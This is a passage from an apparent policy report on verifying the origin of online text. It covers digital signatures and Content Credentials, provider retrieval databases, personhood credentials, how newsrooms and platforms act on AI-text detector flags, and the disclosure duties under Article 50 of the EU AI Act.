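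As a rough example, suppose 90 of every 1,000 articles a newsroom receives are machine-written, and 63 of those come from the three companies that mark text. If each company's test catches 95% of its own model's articles, the newsroom finds 60 of the 90. With the combined false positive rate of 3%, it also wrongly flags 27 human-written articles, so 31% of its flags are wrong. About 3% of the articles without a flag are machine-written, compared with 9% of all the articles it receives.

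These assumptions are favourable because they require long, undisguised articles and access to all three tests. The catch rate would be much lower on short posts, and an influence operation that had switched to an open-weight model would be flagged only by chance.

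## Proof of who wrote or published a text

An honest newspaper can prove that its articles are its own by adding a digital signature, which lets a reader's software check who published a text and whether anyone has changed it since. This verifiable information is called provenance. Newspapers have good reason to provide it, whereas the operator of an influence campaign gains nothing by marking its articles as machine-written. Related methods can show that a real person holds a social media account. Few news organisations sign their text yet, and even a valid signature can't prove that a person wrote it.

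### How a signature works

The outlet's software first creates two mathematically related keys. The outlet keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Signing and checking an article then takes four steps:

1. The outlet's software runs the article through a hash function, a formula that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint.
2. It combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce a signature, which the outlet publishes with the article.
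3. The reader's software calculates the fingerprint of the article it has received.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this fingerprint.

Changing a single character in a text produces a completely different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes those first eight characters to ef537f25.

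A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the article's fingerprint is 9, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The outlet calculates 9⁷, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 15, as the signature. The reader's software calculates 15³ = 3,375, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 9, which matches the fingerprint. If someone alters the article and its fingerprint becomes 10, the two numbers no longer match and the check fails. Anyone could work out the private key from a number as small as 33, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

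The reader's software must also confirm whose public key it is using. A certificate links the key to the news outlet and is issued by a company that has checked the outlet's identity. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a Verified News Publishers List that software can check, and names the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada among the list's first participants (IPTC, 2026). A publisher's certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year.

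### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the outlet's private key signed this exact text, but it isn't evidence that the text is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that readers still have to decide how far they trust the signer. IPTC verifies that the organisations on its list publish news, but doesn't judge the quality or accuracy of that news.

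A signature also doesn't show who or what wrote the text. Oregon Live could sign its AI-drafted weather forecasts as validly as a reporter's story. A publisher can declare its use of AI in the signed information, but the software that reads the declaration doesn't check the text itself. The company that bought Space Daily could presumably have taken over a signing key along with the title, then used it to sign the articles it published under the name of an invented NASA engineer.

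A content farm could copy a reporter's story and sign it with its own key. A trusted timestamp can show which site signed the story first, but not which one wrote it.

### Content Credentials for text

The main standard for signing media, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a program collects statements about a piece of content, such as how someone made or edited it, and signs them together as the main record. Only approved software and devices can now sign this record, so the signature identifies the tool and not the publisher. IPTC therefore advises publishers to add a second signature with their own certificate.

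Photographs and videos have room for a credential inside the file, but plain text is only a string of characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, from the company that wrote C2PA's text specification, supports three solutions. Whether the credential survives depends on what a reader does with the article:

| Where the credential is | Reader copies the whole article | Reader quotes one paragraph | Reader takes a screenshot |
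|---|---|---|---|
| In the hidden header of a web page | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| In a hidden comment in the source file | Lost, unless the reader copies the source | Lost | Lost |
| In invisible characters at the end of the text | Survives, unless the new site removes them | Lost | Lost |

The third method uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally control how the character before them looks. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. A program can therefore write any credential as a row of invisible characters. A 5,000-byte credential would need 5,000 of them, which would fit easily in a web page but not in a social media post limited to a few hundred characters.

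In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for Unicode's technical committee, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that this use of variation selectors breaks the Unicode Standard's rules, though they accept that it is unlikely to disrupt search or display. Even Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, seems doubtful about signing plain text. In January 2026, Young and colleagues described signed metadata as usable for text only in formats such as Office documents and PDF files.

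Quotations are harder to verify than full copies. The signature covers the whole article, so even an accurate excerpt has a different fingerprint. An outlet could sign each paragraph separately, but then someone could leave out the paragraph in which a politician denies an accusation, and every remaining signature would still be valid. An article also stops matching its signature after harmless changes, such as when a website replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, and the software can't distinguish these from malicious edits.

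The software also skips part of the file when it computes the fingerprint. The fingerprint can't include the credential, because adding the credential would then change the fingerprint. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a critique from April 2026, argues that this makes C2PA's protection too narrow and calls for checks that would detect a change to any part of a file, including non-C2PA metadata.

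A publisher can keep a copy of the credential in an online registry, which C2PA recommends for formats that can't hold one. A reader's software could then find it through a watermark or a fingerprint that tolerates small changes. This might recover the credentials of some copied articles, but IPTC warns that such matching is statistical and produces both false matches and missed ones.

### Who signs text in 2026

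Most signed news is pictures and video. IPTC's July 2026 list of public uses includes France Télévisions, which signs its daily news broadcast. LinkedIn displays credentials on images and videos, and TikTok uses them to label AI-generated uploads. No outlet on the list signs the text of its articles. In October, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial on "some of our digital content", without specifying whether this included text.

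Readers seldom see the credentials that exist. Browsers don't display them by default, so people need an extension or a separate checking tool. Most ways of uploading a file to another site remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

In Japan, the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun and other companies introduced Originator Profile, a project aimed more directly at articles. It attaches a signature to articles and advertisements so that readers can identify the publisher even on another site. Vijay (2023), in *Originator Profile*, described it as still in testing. The Japan Times (2024), which belongs to the project, reported a successful experiment in 2023 and said some publishers planned to start using the system by the end of 2024. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Asia-Pacific 2026-05-21* (2026) record that members were still discussing when to release the browser extension.

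Low adoption limits what anyone can conclude from a missing signature. Suppose 5% of the articles a reader sees are fakes, none of them signed. If outlets sign 5% of genuine articles, the share of fakes among unsigned articles is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 5.2%

which is hardly different from before. If they sign 99% of genuine articles, the share rises to 84%. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will eventually be a warning sign. But the remaining 16% would be genuine articles, many of them probably from small outlets that could not afford the certificate or the work of adding signatures to their publishing system.

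### Cloned outlets

Signatures are most useful against sites that imitate a real newspaper, as some CopyCop sites did with Le Monde and Ouest-France. A text detector can't reliably distinguish the clone from the original. Most of the clone's pages can be stories copied from the real newspaper, which a detector would correctly classify as human-written, and the real newspaper may publish some machine-written articles.

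A check of origin doesn't depend on the writing style. The operators of a cloned site can copy Le Monde's logo, layout and bylines, but they can't sign an article with the newspaper's private key. They also can't use the address lemonde.fr, so they have to register a similar one and rely on readers not noticing the difference. The padlock that browsers show beside an address only confirms a secure connection to that address, so a cloned site can have one too.

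The simplest check is to compare an article's web address with the one the newspaper is known to use, or to look for the story on the newspaper's own site. A platform could automatically compare every link that displays a known outlet's name with a list of that outlet's real addresses. This would work today without signatures, and it would also catch a cloned site whose articles were written entirely by humans.

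Signatures would also help when a story has left its original address, for instance for a messaging group. However, the operators of a cloned site would leave the signature out. The reader's software could treat an unsigned article as suspicious only if it had a record that Le Monde signs all its articles.

Neither method helps much against an invented outlet such as DC Weekly. The site did not imitate a particular newspaper, so there was no genuine address or key to compare with its own. A check could show only that the site was unknown.

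### Searching a provider's own records

A signature identifies a text's publisher. An AI company could also check whether its model wrote a text by storing everything the model generates, as Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). When someone submits a suspicious article, a program searches the database for the most similar stored text and flags the article if the similarity is above a threshold. Because the search can compare meaning as well as exact words, it can recognise reworded output.

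Krishna and colleagues tested the search on a database of 15 million texts from one model. The search caught 80% to 97% of reworded machine-written texts, depending on the setting, and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites a harder test in which more extensive rewording reduced accuracy by 75%, though some of those texts may have lost their original meaning.

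A popular chatbot could generate 15 million texts in a day, and each one stored in the database adds a chance of an accidental match. With a false positive rate of 1%, a human-written text has an average of about 0.01 accidental matches. A database 1,000 times as large would give about ten per text at the same threshold. This estimate assumes that matches are independent, but many chatbot answers resemble each other, so the real increase would probably be smaller. To limit accidental matches, the company would have to require a closer match, which would make reworded text harder to find.

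The stored text may also include other people's words. If a reporter asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an article, the corrected article goes into the database, and a later search will find a near-perfect match for the reporter's own work.

The privacy risks are considerable because the company would have to keep outputs that users might want deleted, including answers to medical questions and drafts of personal letters. An employer who obtained an anonymous complaint could submit it to find out whether a chatbot had helped write it. Limiting searches to approved investigators would reduce this risk but make the service less useful to newsrooms. Deleting outputs after a month would also protect users, but an article written two months earlier would then have no match.

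Each company can search only its own records, so this method, like watermarking, can't detect text that people generated with open-weight models on their own computers.

### One person, one credential

On social media, the aim is often to find out whether a hundred accounts belong to a hundred people. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to prove this without revealing anyone's name:

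1. A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are real and don't already have a credential from it.
2. The issuer gives them a credential, which they keep on their phone.
3. When they join a platform, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also gives the platform a pseudonym that is always the same for that person on that platform. If the person tries to open a second account, the platform recognises the pseudonym and can refuse.

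In simplified form, the phone could calculate the pseudonym as

pseudonym = hash(secret number, name of platform)

Because the platform's name is part of the calculation, Reddit and X would receive unrelated pseudonyms for the same person. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can connect the two pseudonyms, even if the platforms and the issuer share all their records.

Personhood credentials would address manufactured agreement more directly than a text detector can. An operator who wants 1,000 accounts on one platform would need 1,000 credentials, however well a language model writes the posts. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers so that no single one can decide who takes part in online life. But if a platform accepted credentials from three issuers, one person could open three accounts, and the operator would need only 334 people. Some people would also sell or lend their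 credentials. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 1,000 credentials would cost $20,000, which a state could easily afford but many smaller operators could not.

A credential holder can still publish text written by a chatbot. Many of the machine-written posts on Medium and Quora may come from real people, and credentials would not remove those posts. The Zurich researchers could also have used their own credentials on Reddit. They would have had far fewer than 34 accounts, but users still could not have known that the trauma counsellor was invented, because the credential does not show a person's profession or experience.

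### Human checks on platforms

Platforms have mostly introduced weaker checks. In May 2025, after the Zurich experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would work with outside services to verify that users were human. In October 2026, X began requiring flagged accounts to pass a test meant to show that a real person uses them, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). A person could pass such a test and then let software run the account, or pass it for several accounts.

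McKay (2026) reports in *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon* that Reddit also plans to become a "primarily logged-in experience". Huffman's stated reason was personalisation, and bots can have logins too.

World ID is closer to a personhood credential. Its makers use an eye-scanning device called the Orb to check that nobody registers twice. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that the foundation raised the money in July 2026 to expand World ID's use on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. None of the three is a major source of news or political discussion.

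Checking only suspicious accounts would spare most people the inconvenience and make a detector's errors less harmful. In the earlier example of bot detection, 55% of the flagged accounts belonged to people. On a platform with a million accounts, the detector would flag 9,900 people and 8,200 bots. Suppose the platform, instead of banning them all, gives each one a test that no bot passes and that 5% of people fail or refuse. It would then ban 495 people, about 6% of the banned accounts. This advantage would shrink if many bots could pass the test.

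### Anonymity and exclusion

A credential that identifies a publisher can also expose a source. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. A word processor could expose an employee in the same way by signing a document they intend to leak.

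C2PA's standard lets people remove sensitive information, but IPTC reports that many tools don't yet support this well. IPTC advises newsrooms to strip all existing credentials before publication and add only information they are willing to vouch for. The newsroom then signs the article, and the source stays anonymous to the public. This protects sources who reach a newsroom safely, but not someone who posts the document directly.

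Personhood credentials don't reveal names to platforms, but the issuer still has to meet or identify each person once. A government that issues them could refuse one to a dissident, who would then be excluded from any platform that required one. People without identity documents or a suitable phone would also be excluded. Adler and colleagues recognise these risks to access and free expression.

Current identity checks raise a more immediate privacy concern. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* (February 2026) warns that British users may have to submit facial scans to Persona, a private company, to use major platforms. These checks estimate whether someone is old enough but don't limit them to one account, so users would give up biometric data without gaining much protection from bot networks. A platform could leave reading and ordinary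 posting open to everyone and ask for a personhood credential only where the number of people matters, such as in a poll or petition.

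## How newsrooms, platforms and advertisers use detectors

Few articles and posts carry a signature or a watermark that outsiders can test, so most organisations that look for machine-written text use a detector. When the detector flags a text, an advertiser may stop buying space on the website, an editor may telephone the writer, and a social network may show the post to fewer people. Most large platforms allow machine-written text. Their rules mainly target spam and false accounts, which the platforms can often identify without deciding who or what wrote the text.

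### From a score to a decision

Careful use of a detector takes seven steps. This table follows an opinion piece that a stranger has submitted to a newspaper:

| Step | What the editor does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Gathers the article and the writer's earlier work | Long quotations count towards the writer's score |
| Score | Runs the text through a detector | The detector has never seen this kind of writing, or the text is too short |
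| Set a threshold | Decides which scores need attention | The editor keeps the seller's default, chosen for other texts |
| Gather other evidence | Checks the writer's identity, drafts and sources | The "other evidence" is a second detector with the same weaknesses |
| Review | Weighs everything together | A high score makes ordinary phrases look suspicious |
| Act | Publishes, asks questions or rejects | The penalty is too severe for the evidence |
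| Hear an appeal | Lets the writer respond | The same software makes the decision again |

A second detector adds less evidence than it seems to. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written articles. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same article only 0.01% of the time. But detectors trained on similar texts tend to fail on the same articles. If the second also flags half of the articles that the first gets wrong, the overlap is 0.5%, which is 50 times as high. A phone call is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the same features of the text.

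Editors also seldom find out about their false positives. A reader may expose a machine-written column after a newspaper publishes it, but an honest writer who is turned away goes elsewhere, and the editor may go on believing that the detector was right.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on the action that follows. Suppose a wrong action against a human-written text does r times as much harm as letting a machine-written one through. If s is the share of flags that are right, acting on every flag does more good than harm when s is greater than (1 − s) × r, or

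s > r ÷ (1 + r)

Combining this with the base-rate formula gives the highest false positive rate the user can accept:

FPR < (TPR × b) ÷ ((1 − b) × r)

This table assumes that 5% of texts are machine-written and that the detector catches 90% of them. The values of r are invented:

| Action | r | Share of flags that must be right | Highest acceptable false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone a writer before publication | 0.1 | 9% | 47% |
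| Keep an advertisement off a page | 0.25 | 20% | 19% |
| Show a post to fewer people | 3 | 75% | 1.6% |
| Publicly accuse a writer | 50 | 98% | 0.09% |

Almost any detector is accurate enough to give an editor reason to call the writer and ask politely about an article. Very few are accurate enough to justify an accusation without other evidence, so an editor can set a low threshold for calling and require much more evidence before rejecting the article.

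A newspaper can estimate the false positive rate on its own kind of writing by running the detector over articles it published before ChatGPT's release. To confirm a rate below 0.09%, it would need to test more than 3,000 such articles and get no flags. The estimate could still be too low if the detector's developers had trained it on the same archive.

### Keeping advertisements off content farms

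When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the advertising space while the page loads. NewsGuard sells a list of AI content farms that advertisers can use to avoid bidding for space on those sites. Pangram's detector finds the sites, and NewsGuard's analysts check them. Brands and their agencies can use the list inside ad-buying platforms such as The Trade Desk or license it directly. NewsGuard had earlier found as many as 141 well-known brands advertising on such sites within two months.

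Judging whole sites gives the detector far more text than judging one article. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, and analysts investigate every site where it flags at least five of 50 articles. If the errors were independent, fewer than one in 5,000 human-written sites would reach five flags. The real rate would be higher, because articles on one site often share a style that the detector may misjudge. NewsGuard's criteria refer to a "substantial portion" of machine-written content, but its announcement gives no figure for that portion.

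The number of new sites is also low enough for human review. NewsGuard reports 300 to 500 a month, so analysts would have to confirm 10 to 17 a day and reject any false positives.

Wrongly excluding a site harms an advertiser little, since it can buy space elsewhere, but may harm the publisher much more. If many advertisers use the same list, one mistake could remove a large part of a small news site's income, so the r of 0.25 in the table is too low from the publisher's point of view. A publisher that does use AI can avoid meeting NewsGuard's criteria by clearly disclosing that use.

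### Screening submissions

The news and opinion site Antiwar.com found that it could not rely on a detector alone to decide which submissions to reject. In *Antiwar.com’s Fight To Keep the Scourge of AI-Generated Articles Off Our Site*, Anzalone and Garris (2026) describe how the site changed its procedure after receiving AI-generated articles under deceptive identities from spring 2026 onwards. The site had published some of them before discovering the problem.

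After a warning about two authors, the staff began running articles through detection programs. They found that the programs overestimated AI use, particularly in clean, logical and well-written articles. They contacted the authors rather than reject every flagged article, and some authors refused to speak on the phone. In July, one author's article arrived from a different author's email address.

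Antiwar.com's staff then had ChatGPT review a year of opinion articles and the metadata in the original Word files. It identified two clusters of suspicious authors. One was the two authors from the first warning, and the other was at least three more whose files had strikingly similar metadata. The site now has ChatGPT check every submission's style and metadata, along with the author's biography and past articles. If ChatGPT flags an article, the editors either reject it or speak to the author by phone or video before publishing it.

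Using ChatGPT to judge style is the weakest part of this procedure. In the experiment with practised readers, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 11% of human-written articles even with detailed instructions. A newer model may do better, but Antiwar.com has not published an error rate. Anzalone and Garris note that ChatGPT's output included a caveat that its results were assessments, not conclusions. The shared email address and the similar files are stronger evidence because they don't depend on whether an article sounds like a chatbot.

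In November, OpenAI's investigators told Antiwar.com about a covert Iranian influence operation that was using AI to pitch opinion articles to English-language publications. The authors they named included both of those in Cluster A. This is good confirmation, since OpenAI had run its own investigation. Cluster B has no comparable confirmation. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said only that it looked like a different operation trying a similar approach.

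Nimmo thought the Iranian operators had turned to established publications because posting across social media was not reaching their audience well enough.

A phone call helps editors check whether the author exists and can discuss the article, but not who paid for it. An author may also have an innocent reason to refuse a call, such as hiding from a government. The calls are a considerable burden for a site with few staff. Responsible Statecraft, another foreign policy publication, strictly bans AI-generated content, according to its editor-in-chief, Kelley Vlahos, but editors still have to work out which submissions break such a ban.

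### Invented freelancers

Some newsrooms have identified fake writers through their paperwork. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-generated column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the name on the invoice did not match. Wired had caught the supposed freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" in the same way in 2025. Both Wired and Business Insider removed articles under that byline.

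Both problems came to light late because publications usually deal with payment after commissioning or publishing an article. Asking for payment details at the start might have prevented publication. A mismatch between the byline and the name on the payment details gives the editor a reason to ask, though it doesn't prove fraud, since honest writers also use pen names or invoice through a company.

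Checking a story's facts can expose a fabrication even earlier, while it is still a pitch. Blanchard pitched another editor a story about a secretive training site in a former Colorado mining town called Gravemont. Press Gazette reported in August 2025 that the town did not exist. A map search would have been more useful than a detector, and it would have exposed the pitch whether AI or a person had invented the town.

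Detectors can also miss false quotations. Tobitt reports that The New York Times attributed words to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that were an AI-generated summary of his views. A detector could easily have classified the article as human-written because of the text around the quotation. Comparing the quotation with a recording or transcript would have revealed the error.

Identity checks don't catch real writers who break a publication's AI rules. The Australian news site Crikey removed a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT for editing, which the site's policy prohibited. The Sydney Morning Herald took down a piece by an academic who acknowledged that AI had helped her write it. In such cases, an editor needs a clear rule on text that combines human and AI writing before using a detector.

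### Wikipedia's two rules

In March 2026, English Wikipedia's volunteer community banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to copyedit their own writing or translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. Separate rules cover what editors may quickly delete.

In August 2025, Wikipedia's community extended speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week, to suspected machine-written articles. It typically applies to articles with evidence that is hard to explain any other way, such as a chatbot's reply to its user ("Here is your Wikipedia article on") or references to works that don't exist. A guide for editors also lists weaker signs, such as many em dashes or the word "moreover", but these occur in plenty of human writing too. Requiring strong evidence is sensible because deleting an article without discussion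 is drastic. A fabricated reference is also a good reason to delete an article, whoever wrote it.

Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people when they paste text with traces of a chatbot's formatting data. People see the warning before they publish, and it isn't an accusation, so a false alarm does little harm. The check can't detect chatbot text without those traces.

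### What the platforms prohibit

Social networks and search engines mostly regulate behaviour. By early December 2026, their rules were roughly as follows:

| Service | Spam and false accounts | Machine-written text as such |
|---|---|---|
| X | Suspected bots must show that a person runs the account | Automatic AI labels in development; coverage of plain text unclear |
| Facebook and Instagram | Action against scams and false accounts | New labelling rule names images, video and audio, not text |
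| Reddit | Suspected bots must pass a human check | Allowed, but individual communities can ban it |
| LinkedIn | Action against automation tools | Allowed, but generic posts reach fewer people |
| Google Search | Ban on mass-produced pages meant to manipulate rankings | Allowed |

X's human check asks for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). A person who pastes in chatbot text can pass it. X also lets businesses run chatbot accounts that answer customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X launches API for business chatbot accounts*). In August, X said it had found a network of 200,000 inauthentic Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them allegedly focused on opposing AI data centres (Moon, 2026, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). X could remove all 200,000 for being false accounts, regardless of what they wrote or how they wrote it.

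X is also developing labels that explain why its system flagged a post for AI content and how the poster used AI. According to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026), creators will be able to dispute the reasons, and X hopes to train the system on their feedback. X would need to use this feedback carefully, because the people who object are not a random sample of those flagged and may include spammers.

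When Reddit announced its human-verification checks in March 2026, it said it would look at signs such as how quickly an account tries to post. Its policies don't prohibit using AI to write posts and comments, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts that fail the check may face restrictions, while useful bots receive an "[APP]" label.

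Brands post disguised advertising on Reddit in the hope that ChatGPT or Gemini will repeat it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). These posts break the spirit of the forum whether a marketer writes them by hand or uses a chatbot, and only a rule against hidden advertising covers both cases.

Google Search's spam policy has prohibited "scaled content abuse" since March 2024. The term means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings instead of helping readers, whether people or software write them. The policy has not kept AI content farms out of Google's products, which still supplied most of the French sites' visits in April 2026.

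Meta announced on 2 December 2026 that it would limit the reach of unlabeled, realistic AI-generated content on Facebook and Instagram. The material covered includes images, video and audio, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta will notify creators, who can then add the label or request a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule will no longer be recommended to new audiences. The announcement does not mention text, so a machine-written post under an invented name would have to break some other rule for Meta to limit its reach.

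### LinkedIn's measure of slop

LinkedIn tries to judge whether a post is worth reading. The Decoder reports that Laura Lorenzetti, its executive editor, accepts AI as a writing aid but objects to its overuse, "especially at scale and in an automated way". A general ban on AI-generated posts would affect a large part of the site, since Pangram found in July 2026 that they made up more than 40% of long-form posts, according to Slashdot's *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts* (2026). Pangram estimates its error rate at about one in 10,000, according to 404 Media. If that is even roughly right, false positives can't explain a share that high.

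LinkedIn says its system for recognising generic posts is 94% accurate, but The Next Web points out that the company has released no data on false positives. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are generic. At 94% accuracy, the system would make 60 errors. These could all be generic posts that it missed, or they could all be good posts that it wrongly flagged, in which case 7.5% of good posts would lose readers. LinkedIn generally leaves flagged posts up but limits their distribution beyond the author's own network, according to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*.

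On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" button and announced the removal of its own "enhance your post" tool. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Members used the button more than a million times in about two weeks. Most people are poor at recognising machine-written text, so their clicks are better evidence that they dislike a post than that a machine wrote it. A group could also use the button against someone whose opinions it opposes. LinkedIn says it has safeguards against targeted misuse and plans to notify authors who receive a lot of this feedback, according to ContentGrip's *LinkedIn says 1M users flagged “AI slop” posts in two weeks*.

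Srinivasan also said that views of AI slop had fallen by 40% in recent weeks. TechSpot notes that this figure covers only what LinkedIn classifies as slop, and that the company has not said whether the total amount of AI-generated content is falling. Slop that the system fails to recognise would not appear in the figure.

### Wrong accusations and exaggerated claims

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' essays into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written them, and temporarily withheld grades when it answered yes. The university later cleared several students, while one admitted using ChatGPT. A chatbot has no record of what it generated for other users, so ChatGPT's answer was a guess. Antiwar.com's procedure is better because an author can respond before the editors decide.

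Sellers can encourage misplaced confidence in detectors. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, hardly better than tossing a coin. Workado had said it developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the commission alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing.

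The commission's order, which became final in August 2025, prohibits Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence. It sets no minimum accuracy for detectors in general. A newsroom should therefore ask a seller which texts it tested the detector on, how many human-written ones the detector wrongly flagged, and at what threshold.

### Automatic action

One reason to act on flags automatically is the amount of text. In the first section's example, a detector checked 1,000,000 posts and flagged 54,500 of them. If those posts were one day's output and each flag took a minute to review, the platform would need about 114 people working eight-hour shifts. Another reason is that a false story can spread before a reviewer reaches it. X increased its use of automated tagging because it is much faster, and Reddit says AI tools cut its response time for hateful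 or violent content from hours to under five seconds, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

Researchers who build and test detectors are more cautious. Trokhymovych and colleagues want a person to review each suspected bot before a platform acts, and Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors to discipline people. In the example, 9,500 of the 54,500 flags were wrong.

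Meta's moderation, which covers much more than AI text, illustrates the risk. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reports that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals often led only to more AI. A month later, Meta claimed that wrong decisions in content review had fallen by more than 60%, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many mistakes remain without knowing how many there were before.

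The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of a platform's error rate. If only 5% of the 9,500 wrongly flagged authors appealed, the platform would hear from 475 of them and could greatly underestimate the rate. It could measure the rate properly by investigating a random sample of flags, including those nobody disputed.

Speed matters less if the platform can easily reverse the action. It could automatically slow a post's spread, tell the author why, and restore it after a successful appeal, though by then a post about breaking news may have lost most of its value. Reddit leaves a similar choice to its volunteer moderators, who decide whether its optional Rules Hub reports suspected violations or removes them. The tool uses language models to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rules. Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August 2026, according to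 *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (Horne, 2026).

Before a platform permanently bans an account, a human reviewer needs to see more than the text and its detector score. A reviewer who sees only those will probably just approve the detector's decision. Posting times, links to other accounts and the author's reply give the reviewer a chance to catch a mistake.

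## Disclosure laws and what labels do to readers

Most platforms allow machine-written text without a label, but since 2 August 2026 European Union law has required some publishers to disclose it. Publishers don't need a label if a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes responsibility for it, so readers can't assume that an unlabelled article is human-written. In most experiments on news, labels either made little difference or made people slightly more doubtful of both true and false stories. Labels also did not make machine-written arguments measurably less persuasive.

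### Article 50 of the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of "deep fake" leaves out text, but Article 50 has separate rules that cover it:

| Who has to act | What they have to do | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI systems that converse with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of AI systems that generate text | Mark the output so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
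| Organisations and professionals who publish machine-written or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Tell readers, unless the editorial exemption applies | 2 August 2026 |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The extra four months applied only to marking, so publishers had to start labelling in August. An article that a model wrote in July needed a label if it was published in September, but not if it was published before 2 August.

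The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people may want to debate. A newspaper's machine-written summary of an article about a town council would count, as would a storm warning that a weather service posts on social media. Fantasy novels and most advertising copy would not count. Neither would a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, because nobody has published it.

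The guidelines also list bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves as AI. An organisation that builds such a bot for its own use counts as the provider, so the duty would still apply even if it sells nothing. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

### The editorial exemption

A publisher can omit the label if two conditions are met. A person must have reviewed the text or an editor must have controlled its content, and a person or company must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission sets fairly strict standards for both:

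- Reviewers need relevant knowledge and must examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts.
- Editors must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.
- A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. Nor is a written policy that nobody applies.
- Readers must be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.
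- The exemption lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

The exemption makes sense for newspapers, because a reader harmed by a false article has someone to hold responsible, whoever drafted it. But it is difficult to police, because readers can't see whether a review took place and the EU's voluntary code does not ask publishers to document the review of each article. An authority that doubts a publisher's claim to have reviewed its articles may have to rely on indirect evidence, such as obvious errors or an implausible number of articles.

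### One article, three publishers

Suppose a model writes a 600-word article about a French city's plan to close a hospital. The subject is clearly of public interest, but whether the article needs a label depends on who publishes it:

| Publisher | What happens before publication | Label required? |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper | An editor checks the facts and approves the article | No |
| A content farm | Software posts the article automatically | Yes |
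| An anonymous account abroad | The operator pastes the article into a post | Depends on who runs the account |

The newspaper's article may still contain a watermark, because the AI company has to mark its output no matter who publishes it. Finding a watermark therefore doesn't show that the newspaper broke the law.

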